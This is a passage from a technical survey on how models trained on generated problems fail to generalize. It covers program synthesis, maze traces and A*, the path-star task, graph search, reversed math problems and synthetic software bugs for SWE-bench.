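Program synthesis had the same problem years earlier. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) retrained a published Karel network, which solved 73.5% of the standard test problems. They then kept the test programs but generated new grids, with the sizes and the numbers of walls and markers spread as evenly as possible. Accuracy fell to 27.9%, and it was 0.04% on one set of grids crowded with large piles of markers.

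The network also often failed on very simple programs. It solved 99% of the test programs that contained only actions, with no loops or conditions. But when Shin and colleagues generated such programs themselves, it solved 16% of those with one action and 73% of those with eight. Every program in the original data had at least two actions, including at least one "move", so the network had never trained on "turn left" by itself. Adding short programs to the training set raised accuracy on one-action programs to only 20%.

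Their general remedy is to choose a property of the data, such as the length of a program, and filter the generator's output until all its values are about equally common. The filter keeps a sample with probability

(p_min + ε) / (p + ε),

where p is the share of samples with the same value of the property, p_min is the share of the rarest value, and ε is a small constant. Suppose 80% of programs are short, 20% are long, and ε is zero. The filter keeps every long program and a quarter of the short ones, which leaves equal numbers of each. It has thrown away 60% of the samples. A larger ε wastes fewer but leaves the data less even, and the average number of draws per kept sample is never more than 1 + 1/ε. As with the statistical features in the logic data, someone has to know which properties to balance.

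In Karel, retraining the network on evened-out grids raised its accuracy by 42 to 69 points on 12 test sets with unusual mixtures of walls and markers, but lowered it on the original distribution. Shin and colleagues call that loss minor. Suh and Timen (2020) reran the experiment in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* and found a loss of almost 13 points, from 73.4% to 60.7%, while the average over the 12 unusual sets rose from 29.6% to 62.5%.

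The benefit on problems written by people is much less clear. Shin and colleagues collected 36 Karel exercises from programming courses, of which the original network solved four and the one trained on evened-out data solved seven. Most of these exercises come with fewer than five examples, often only one, while both networks had trained only with five. When the researchers varied the number of examples in training, the original network solved 12 and the other solved 11. The exercises' grids resembled the original training grids, so spreading the grids evenly could help little. Filtering produced small gains on a much simpler task, arithmetic modulo 10, averaging 2.8 and 5.0 points for two generators.

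### When the program restricts its inputs

Suh and Timen also tried the method on DeepCoder, a language for manipulating lists of integers. Many inputs are invalid for a given DeepCoder program. For example, a program that removes odd numbers and returns the first number left can't run on a list of only odd numbers. The filter therefore reduced the distance from an even distribution by only 11%, compared with over 90% in Karel.

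Their alternative uses an evolutionary algorithm to vary the generator's range of integers and list lengths, looking for settings where the network fails most often. The researchers add problems with those settings to the training data, retrain, and repeat. This search looks for whole distributions of problems that the network handles badly, whereas Welleck and colleagues had searched for individual integrals that a model got wrong. The table shows accuracy on programs of five lines.

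| Training inputs | Standard test | Small-number test | Integers 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 | 18.8 | 60.4 |
| Standard, evened out | 95.4 | 21.8 | 62.0 |
| Biased toward small numbers | 51.8 | 97.4 | 44.0 |
| Found by the search | 94.0 | 89.0 | 70.0 |

The search closed most of the gap between the two generators and barely lowered performance on the standard test. It could choose narrow ranges around zero, so some of its training data probably resembled the small-number test. The last column is a better guide to performance on new distributions, and the gain there was about ten points.

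### Three ways to spread the programs

Pre-trained language models still depend on the training distribution. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that fine-tuning made them much better at inferring programs from examples, but only when the test problems were in-distribution. Nobody knows exactly which programs were in these models' pre-training data, so it is hard to say how new a test problem is.

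Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this by training small transformers from scratch on a language whose programs they could list almost completely. There are about seven million, each applying up to six operations (arithmetic, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm or square root) to a single input x. Each problem consists of 1,000 input-output pairs, and any program that reproduces them all counts as correct.

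Programs can be similar in how they are written or in what they compute, and they often share one similarity without the other. For instance, x × x and x / x differ by one symbol, but the first is a parabola and the second is constant. The researchers measured both kinds of similarity and drew three training sets of a million programs. The syntactic set covers program structures evenly, and the semantic set covers the shapes of the programs' graphs evenly. The diverse set samples evenly from the distinct functions and keeps different ways of writing each. The table shows the percentage solved with one guess.

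| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Semantic | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

The semantic model scores highest on its own test but loses two thirds of its accuracy on the other two. The diverse model stays at about 19% on all three tests and even beats the syntactic model on that model's own test, but it scores nearly 12 points below the semantic model on the semantic test. The semantic training set is very even by one measure, yet the model trained on it transfers worst. Evening out a distribution can therefore help or hurt, depending on which property is made even.

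These scores probably overstate how well the models handle new functions. The researchers separated training programs from test programs, but the same function could appear in both, written differently. In a second experiment, they kept only the shortest program for each function, and the best score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They conclude that the models had relied on the alternative versions. The new training sets were also a tenth the size, so removing those versions may not account for the whole fall.

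### New frequencies and new programs

All three sets draw on the same seven million programs and differ only in how often each kind appears. Voigt and colleagues use the term "density generalization" for success when only these frequencies change. Support generalization is success on programs that the training distribution could never produce. To test it, they trained models only on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of one of the two similarity spaces, then tested them on the remaining 20%.

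Accuracy was 13.1% on both central and outlying programs when the outlying programs had unfamiliar behaviour. When they had unfamiliar structure, accuracy fell from 18.8% on central programs to 13.0% on outlying ones, a relative drop of 30%. The models could use familiar constructions to produce new kinds of graph, but had more trouble writing new constructions. Part of the drop could be because outlying programs are harder for any model. Training another model on programs from both regions and comparing its scores on the two would show how much.

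Larger models did better on every test, but computing power had to double each time to add roughly the same number of points. The gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as the models grew. Allowing ten guesses instead of one raised the scores to 41.6% and 30.5%, but the gap remained. The largest model had only eight layers, so the trend may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

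Almost all the wrong answers were valid programs, and many came close to the target outputs, with mean squared errors of around 0.01 or less. A score based on fit would have counted many of them as successes, as it did for E2E. The models also had to write each program in one attempt, without working through intermediate steps or running a draft to find errors.

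## Path-finding: training on the steps of a search algorithm

In most of the cases so far, models learned from problems and final answers. Two exceptions did well: SimpleLogic models that wrote out every step of forward chaining, and AlphaIntegrator, which learned SymPy's individual steps. Path-finding allows a stricter test of training on steps. The model learns to write a solver trace, the record of a search algorithm's intermediate steps, and a program can check every step it writes. A model that had learned the algorithm would solve any maze, whichever generator made it.

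### A\* on a small grid

A\* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path between two cells of a grid with walls. For every cell it reaches, it stores the number of steps from the start and an estimate of the steps still to go. The usual estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, which is never too high because it ignores walls. Cells that A\* has reached but not yet explored are open. At each turn, it closes the open cell with the smallest sum of these two numbers and opens that cell's free neighbours. When it closes the goal, it traces back through the cells that led there to get a shortest path.

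*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example on a 3 × 3 grid with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). The trace has nine lines, in which "create" means that A\* opens a cell.

| Action | Cell | Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| create | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| close | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| create | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| close | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| create | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
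| create | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| close | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| create | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| close | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The path is (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). After the sixth line, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a sum of 3, and closing (1, 1) first would have led to an equally short path. A problem can therefore have several valid traces. To write a "close" line correctly, a model has to work out from everything it has written which cells are still open, then pick one with the smallest sum.

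### Learning the trace, then shortening it

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. Some models learned to write only the path or plan, and others first wrote a trace of the A\* algorithm's search steps. In one version of the data, A\* broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had exactly one correct trace. Models trained on traces reproduced the whole output exactly for more than 90% of test mazes, even though the traces were thousands of tokens long. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the smallest of these models beat a much larger one that wrote only the path.

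The researchers then shortened the traces. They trained a Sokoban model on a version of A\* that breaks ties at random, so that it would write different traces for the same puzzle. It wrote 32 traces for each training puzzle, and the researchers kept the shortest that ended in an optimal plan, provided it was shorter than the original. They trained the model further on these traces and repeated the process twice. The final model, Searchformer, wrote traces 26.8% shorter on average than those of A\*. With 45 million parameters, it solved 93.7% of 200 test puzzles optimally, compared with 90.8% before the shortening and 86.8% for a model of the same size trained without traces. A model with 757 million parameters, also trained without traces, reached 92.2%, which is within the margin of error of Searchformer's score.

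Lehnert and colleagues conclude that Searchformer found a more efficient way to search. But their filter checked only the final plan and the length of the trace, so it would also have kept traces that left out necessary steps. The test puzzles also came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the results don't show whether the model learned a general method.

Models can also do well on these mazes without training on traces. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), a model with 8 million parameters learned to predict many steps of the path at once and solved 85.5% of the 30 × 30 mazes. A model almost twice as large, trained to predict one token at a time, solved 13.3%.

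### Mazes from other generators

A model that writes a plausible trace and then a correct path may have learned the algorithm. It may instead have learned only the trace's surface form, such as word order and the usual range of the numbers. Or it may find the path by another method, and the trace may be unrelated to the answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by checking the traces and by testing models on mazes from five generators.

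Three of the generators make mazes without loops, so exactly one path joins any two cells. Wilson's algorithm picks each such maze with equal probability, Kruskal's tends to make short dead ends, and randomized depth-first search makes long corridors. All three place corridors on the same 15 × 15 lattice. The other two generators allow loops. "Drunkard's walk" digs out cells along a random walk, leaving caves with open chambers. The last generator, which Lehnert and colleagues used, turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random and keeps the mazes that A\* can solve.

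Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes from either Wilson's algorithm or the random-wall generator. Any legal path to the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved, with a column for each model and a row for each kind of test maze. The figure in brackets is the share of those solutions that came with a valid trace.

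| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson, no traces | Trained on Wilson, correct traces | Trained on Wilson, swapped traces | Trained on random walls, correct traces | Trained on random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
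| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

A\* solves all of these mazes. The model trained on correct traces of Wilson mazes does about as well on Kruskal mazes as on Wilson mazes, but solves none from the two generators that allow loops. On 100 grids with no maze, where the path is trivial, a Wilson-trained model solved five and often kept writing until it ran out of space. So it had not learned A\* as a general method.

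Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a correct answer is a poor sign of a valid trace. This seems too strong for Wilson mazes, where 97.7% of the correct answers came with valid traces, since a model couldn't produce so many long legal searches by luck. However, a valid trace is a legal search, not necessarily the one A\* would make. The checker rejects a trace that enters a wall, opens a cell that isn't a neighbour, or closes a cell that isn't open, but its list of errors doesn't include closing an open cell when another has a smaller sum.

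Correct answers also came with valid traces less often as problems grew. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A\* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes of that difficulty, and 87.9% of the solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the solutions had valid traces.

Written steps carried over between generators in SimpleLogic but not here, probably because of where the trace keeps its information. The SimpleLogic model trained by György and colleagues rewrote the list of known facts after every step, so the next step depended mostly on recent text. An A\* trace never restates which cells are open. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports the same contrast on trees. Transformers reliably learn breadth-first search when the trace contains the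 queue of nodes to visit, but fail at depth-first search when the record of visited nodes is scattered through the trace. Repeating the list of open cells after each A\* step would test this explanation on mazes, but would make the traces much longer.

### Traces from the wrong maze

For the swapped-trace columns in the table, Valmeekam and colleagues kept the mazes and correct paths but shuffled the traces, so that each maze was paired with the record of a search through an unrelated one. The models learned to write a trace for some other maze and then the right path for the maze they were given. None of their traces was valid. With Wilson mazes, they still did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and with random-wall mazes they did far better (89.1% against 56.2%). The advantage remained when the researchers repeated the random-wall training from different initial weights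 and with a different shuffle.

These models must find the path some other way, because the traces they write contain no information about it. A trace might still help by giving the model more computation, since each extra token means another pass through the layers. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces act as additions to the prompt that happen to improve the answer. These experiments provide no direct evidence for either explanation.

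Correct traces might do worse because one mistake in thousands of tokens can make a model that relies on its trace lose the path, while a mistake in an irrelevant trace does no damage. The errors fit this explanation. Across the five test sets, 31% of outputs from the random-wall model trained on correct traces contained malformed steps, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on swapped traces.

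Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct paths did not make the traces more trustworthy. For the random-wall model trained on correct traces, it raised accuracy on random-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward did not depend on the trace, so the training did not penalize invalid traces.

These results refute the claim that training on a method's steps is enough to teach the method, but the content of the steps can still matter. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on Wilson mazes with traces written in English. On depth-first mazes, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces but only 76.6% after training on swapped ones, slightly less than the 78.2% it solved after training without traces.

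In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found something similar with generated school mathematics. The problems come from a generator called iGSM and describe quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs in each manatee. A correct trace computes these quantities in order. The researchers trained small transformers on problems with up to 15 operations. In the table, "shuffled" means the words in the first part of each training trace were in random order. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

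| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The swapped model's 81.7% is below the 87.6% achieved with no trace at all. Most of its successes are on short problems, which a transformer can solve without a trace. Only models whose traces contained relevant steps did well on longer problems. The model with 10% shuffling shows that a trace can be useful without being valid, although the shuffled sentences kept the right names and numbers.

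Even the model trained only on correct traces produced invalid traces for 31.6% of its correct answers on 23-operation problems. It had also learned a pattern from the generator, whose questions are always about the last quantity in a chain of dependencies. When Puduppully and colleagues changed the question to an earlier quantity in 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of the extra steps led toward the quantity in the original question.

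### A method that fails on loops

A network can also learn a real algorithm that works only on its generator's mazes. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied networks that read a maze as an image and apply the same layers repeatedly, more times for larger mazes. The training mazes were 9 × 9, had no loops, and always started at a dead end. One network, DT-Net, solved every test maze of this kind, up to 99 × 99.

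DT-Net's behaviour resembled dead-end filling, which blocks every dead end except the start and goal, then repeats until none remain. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the correct path. A loop has no dead end, so the method leaves it in place, and DT-Net made the same mistake. Its output matched dead-end filling's on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. But when the start had more than one free neighbour, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them all. Adding even a small share of looped mazes to the training set greatly improved accuracy on such mazes.

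### The path-star task

Models can also fail at path-finding when the test problems come from the same generator as the training problems. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which the shortcut comes from how the correct answer is presented during training. The graph is a star, with several arms of equal length leading out from a centre. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to that end.

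Suppose the centre is 7 and the three arms are

7 → 4 → 9 → 2, 7 → 1 → 8 → 5, and 7 → 6 → 3 → 0.

If the goal is 5, the answer is 7, 1, 8, 5. In ordinary training, known as teacher forcing, the model predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes, so it can look for the connection that starts at the latest node.

| Correct path so far | Node to predict | Nodes the lookup allows |
|---|---|---|
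| 7 | 1 | 4, 1 or 6 |
| 7, 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 7, 1, 8 | 5 | 5 |

The lookup gives every node except the first one after the centre, without using the goal. A model that has learned only this rule has to guess which of the three arms to take. Its loss on the path is log 3, or about 1.1, all from that first choice. If it generates a path on its own and starts with 4, it continues to 9 and 2 and reaches the wrong end.

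An easy solution is to work backward from 5 to 8 and then to 1. But once the model predicts the other nodes by lookup, only the first choice provides a training signal for working backward. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this signal is all or nothing, because a model that gets one backward step right and the next one wrong guesses no better than chance. Under some assumptions, they prove that learning from this signal alone takes time exponential in the number of steps.

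The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs of one shape with random labels. The models eventually fitted the training set perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, nearly all the models followed its arm to the end, as the lookup rule predicts. Training on reversed paths, such as 5, 8, 1, 7, removed the difficulty because every node has only one predecessor. Replacing the correct earlier nodes with blanks worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

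### Making the first choice learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as evidence against next-token prediction as a way to learn planning. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replied that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary training. He first confirmed the failure on graphs with as few as nine nodes, even when every batch contained new graphs. He then got at least some models to learn the task in each of these ways:

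- hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes during training
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path, with nearer ones higher
- using any node on the arm as the goal, instead of only the last
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on arms that branch like trees, then testing on plain stars

Under the third change, if the goal in the example is 1, the model can copy the first node from the question. If the goal is 8, the model needs one backward step, and if the goal is 5, it needs two. Training now includes easier versions of the hard choice, and each version prepares the model for the next. The lookup shortcut is still available, so Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut alone doesn't explain the failure. He thinks the original task lacks any smaller problem from which the model could learn the larger one.

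Other results support him. In one variant, the model had to begin by listing each arm's first node with its end node. It learned to find both kinds of node but usually couldn't match them, even though following an arm requires no choice. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from following several connections at once than from planning.

All of Frydenlund's repairs became unreliable as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs had only five arms of 15 nodes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still attributes the original failure to training on the next token. This claim is compatible with Frydenlund's results if it covers only the original form of the task.

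Several other replies make the model predict further ahead. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds a second encoder, which reads the end of the sequence, and trains the model to predict both the next token and the preceding one. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) solves star graphs of several sizes by adding special tokens that predict later ones. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), only the model that learned which tokens would come sooner solved star graphs with five arms of length five, while models that predicted four tokens at once failed.

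On simpler stars, predicting one extra token is enough. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used stars with two arms of five nodes and 500,000 training examples. Models that predicted the next two tokens reached 100%, while models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50%. For a simplified two-layer transformer on an even smaller star, they prove that the extra prediction leads the first layer to find the goal and the second to step back from it. They also tested binary trees, which branch at every node, so the lookup never determines the next step. Ordinary training made some progress there, but predicting several tokens usually did better. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found in a comparison on stories that several methods of this kind made next-token predictions worse.

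### Learning to search without a trace

Transformers can also learn a search algorithm without being shown one. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), small transformers received a graph, a start node and a goal node, and had to name only the next node on a path from start to goal. The researchers compared three ways of generating the graphs. The first connected nodes at random, which rarely produces problems that require looking more than a step or two ahead. The second produced star-shaped graphs. The third, called "balanced", made every search depth equally common and removed regularities that would let a model guess the answer.

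The model trained on random graphs did badly on deeper searches, even at depths that occasionally appeared in its training data. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

The researchers worked out how the model searched by altering its internal values and watching the effect. For every node, the model keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it, and each layer enlarges these sets by merging them. If one layer has established that 8 is reachable from 7 and 5 from 8, the next can conclude that 5 is reachable from 7. The distance covered can double with each layer. This is a search algorithm, but unlike A\* it explores from all nodes at once. A model trained on searches up to 12 steps deep could also do searches of 13 and 14 steps, but none deeper. Larger graphs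 remained hard to learn, even for bigger models or models that wrote out their steps.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give one reason why the choice of training graphs matters so much. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in graphs where no shortest path between two nodes is longer than 3ᴸ steps, which is nine steps for two layers. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the model toward the correct algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the model toward guessing from how many connections each node has. When the researchers removed the training graphs beyond the model's limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

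## Language models trained on generated problems

The path-finding transformers, like most of the models so far, were trained almost entirely on problems from one generator. A general language model is trained on a large amount of text and code before it is trained on generated problems, and researchers usually test it on problems that people wrote. A harmful shortcut would then appear as a high score on the generated problems with little or no gain on the human-written ones.

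### Word problems written around working code

Dynamic programming is a way to plan a series of decisions by working out the best choice in every situation that could arise. A typical textbook problem is to decide how much a warehouse should produce each month when demand is uncertain and storage costs money. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* trains a small language model to turn such a problem into mathematics, then into code that computes the answer. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, expanded 91 solved textbook problems into 113,000 training examples.

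In the forward direction, GPT-4o moves a textbook problem to a new setting, such as transport or investment, and tries to solve the new problem. Its answers can be wrong, unlike the forward answers in integration, because no software can check an answer against a description in words. Even with similar solved examples to consult, GPT-4o solved only 52.3% of a separate set of 132 textbook problems. The pipeline filters out suspect solutions, but many errors remain.

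In the backward direction, the pipeline takes the code that solves a textbook problem, changes numbers such as costs or the length of the plan, and runs it to get the answer. GPT-4o then writes a word problem to fit the code and tries to solve it independently. If its answer matches, the problem goes into the training set. If not, GPT-4o compares its attempt with the correct code, revises its reasoning and tries again. These revisions saved about a fifth of the problems the pipeline would otherwise have discarded. But every backward problem has the same mathematical structure as one of the original 91, so generating more never adds a new kind of problem.

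The researchers compared the two methods by training models on 1,000 to 32,000 examples and testing them on the 132 textbook problems. Backward data gave the fastest gains at small sizes, when reliable answers mattered most, but the gains shrank as the dataset grew. Forward data helped little at small sizes and more at larger ones because its problems were more varied. An even mixture did worse than backward data alone at small sizes but better than either type alone at large sizes.

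Backward data also made RL possible, because computing a reward requires a trustworthy answer. The RL stage used about 8,000 backward problems that GPT-4o had at first failed to solve, plus the original 91. Training on the full set of generated solutions raised the small model's accuracy on the textbook problems from 9.1% to 34.1%, and RL then raised it to 58.3%, above GPT-4o's unaided 38.6%. RL without the earlier training reached only 23.5%.

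The test problems and the original 91 both come from textbooks, so they may share a style. When the researchers moved 114 test problems to medical settings without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 58.8%. They attribute most of the drop to less explicit wording. The model solved two of four medical problems with more complex structures and made minor errors on the other two, but four problems are too few to show how well it handles structures outside its training data.

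### Turning a solved problem around

In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make new problems by swapping the answer to an old one with a number in its text. Suppose the old problem is to find how many apples Ana has if she starts with 12 and buys 3 bags of 6. The answer is 30. In the reversed problem, Ana starts with 12 apples, buys some bags of 6 and ends up with 30, and the solver must find how many bags she bought. The answer, 3, is already known from the old problem.

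A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, rewrites each problem in natural wording and checks that it has a single answer and doesn't reveal that answer. The pipeline accepts the problem only if the model then solves it correctly. This brings back a limit of forward generation, because problems too hard for the model never enter the dataset. The backward half of the dynamic-programming pipeline has the same limit.

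Reversal can also test for memorization, since a model that has memorized a benchmark might give the old answer to the new question. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 20 open models and six benchmarks. Accuracy fell in some cases and rose in others. Nemotron-32B dropped from 71.3% to 43.8% on AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with common sense, while Qwen2.5-32B rose from 4.6% to 36.8% on the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A rise that large suggests that many of the reversed competition problems are easier than the originals.

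The models rarely returned the original answer:

| Benchmark | Answers to reversed problems that match the original answer (%) |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.9 |
| MGSM | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.4 |
| AgentCoMa | 0.2 |

The rate was 5.7% for a cruder version of the GSM8K problems, but those prompts still contained the original question, so a model may have answered that instead. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, but then wrote that a length can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20, which matched the original answer of 20.

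Rates of returning the original answer are mostly higher on older benchmarks, which models are more likely to have seen in training. But a reversed problem states the original answer as one of its facts, so a model could copy it by mistake without having memorized anything. Counting how often models return the other numbers in the problem would help separate memorization from copying. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorization suggestive rather than conclusive.

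Four small models were also trained with RL on either 1,000 GSM8K problems plus their reversals or the same 1,000 problems twice. The reversals gave the better score in 17 of 24 comparisons, though often by a point or less. The largest gain was on MGSM, a multilingual benchmark, where Llama3.1-8B scored 41.4% with reversals and 36.1% with duplicates.

### Bugs inserted into working software

In software, a generator can create a problem by inserting a bug into a working program. Undoing the bug is one correct solution, and the program's own tests are used to check solutions. SWE-bench, which *SERA* (2026) describes, is the usual test of whether the training carries over to real software. The benchmark's tasks come from problems that users reported in 12 Python projects. A model has to edit the code so that the failing tests pass and no other test breaks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks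 that people have checked.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, generated 50,000 bugs in 128 other projects. They had a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, try to fix some of them, then trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 5,000 successful attempts. The trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2%, so training on generated bugs does help with real ones. Some of the gain probably comes from learning how a stronger model searches, edits and tests a large program, which is useful whatever the bug.

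To isolate the effect of the bugs, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on 507 successful attempts for each of four kinds.

| How the bug arises | Median lines changed | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A language model inserts a bug on request | 3 | 5.7 ± 1.5 |
| A program makes random edits, such as changing an operator | 5 | 8.6 ± 1.8 |
| A language model rewrites a function from its description and makes a mistake | 24 | 8.8 ± 1.7 |
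| A language model undoes a real change to the project | 14 | 9.2 ± 1.7 |

Bugs that a language model was asked to write were the least useful for training. Random edits are just as artificial, but they did about as well as accidental mistakes and reversed changes, so artificiality alone doesn't explain the difference. Language models may tend to choose similar bugs when asked for one, and random edits avoid this.

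In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with a more realistic source of accidental bugs. They told Claude Sonnet 4 to add a new feature to a project, and whenever the feature broke an existing test, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they asked it to insert bugs deliberately. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly over different types, much like bugs in real projects. Most of the deliberate ones involved out-of-date stored values or objects that two parts of a program share by mistake. The prompt had suggested bugs of this sort, which explains some of the skew.

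Sonwane and colleagues first trained models on 5,600 successful fixes of older kinds of bug, then either added about 1,200 fixes of one kind of bug or used RL. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs.

| Added training | 32-billion-parameter model (%) | 14-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 41.1 |
| Bugs inserted on request | 49.9 | – |
| SWE-smith bugs | 50.5 | – |
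| Reversed human edits | 50.7 | – |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9 | 40.4 |
| Accidental bugs, with RL | 52.4 | 42.2 |

Accidental bugs plausibly have an advantage as training data, but it is small. The larger model's results favor them, though their lead over reversed human edits is only about six tasks out of 500. Training the smaller model on fixes of accidental bugs slightly lowered its score. Accidental bugs resemble real ones in type but are larger, changing 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-smith.

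These datasets can't include bugs that no test detects. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), whose pipeline produced about 140,000 candidate bugs, describes this as a central limitation of editing functions indiscriminately. The datasets also can't include bugs that the stronger model fails to fix, because the smaller model trains only on the stronger model's successes. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 65.9% of SWE-smith bugs but 41.4% of the accidental ones, so this filter removes a larger share of the harder, accidental bugs. RL avoids this filter but, as with Lyapunov functions, gains nothing from problems that the model in training never solves.

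More recent work trains the generator too. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn correct code into faulty code by reversing 13,407 real bug fixes. In one version, the model describes the change in plain language, and a second model, which isn't told that the change introduces a bug, carries it out. Software engineers compared these bugs with real ones and in 61.2% of cases judged the generated bug more likely to occur in practice. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the comparison measures how typical a bug looks, not exactly how closely it resembles real ones.

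The bugs were also hard. Four recent models fixed 17% to 37% of them, although three of the four solved more than 90% of SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-growth* (2026) addresses more directly how useful bugs are for training, which realism and difficulty don't show. It uses RL to train a bug inserter to make problems that help another model learn. In one project, a teacher model fixed the untrained inserter's bug in one of four attempts, and the student model fixed it in two. After the inserter was trained, the teacher fixed its new bug every time and the student still fixed it only twice, so the student had something to learn from the teacher.

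### Reinforcement learning on generated tasks

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the problem generators. Starting from about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", the model wrote small Python programs that each produce problems of adjustable difficulty and check the answers. Filtering left 418 programs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 16,000 problems from these programs, then tested it on four benchmarks not used in training.

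| Benchmark | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The gains are real but smaller than they look. A language model produced many of the keywords after being shown one problem from each BIG-Bench Hard task, so the training covered similar topics. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gap on that benchmark shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8, which suggests that RL partly taught the model a way of reasoning that examples could also bring out. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B already scored 89.7% on GSM8K, so some of the nine-point gain on that benchmark may depend on the prompt.

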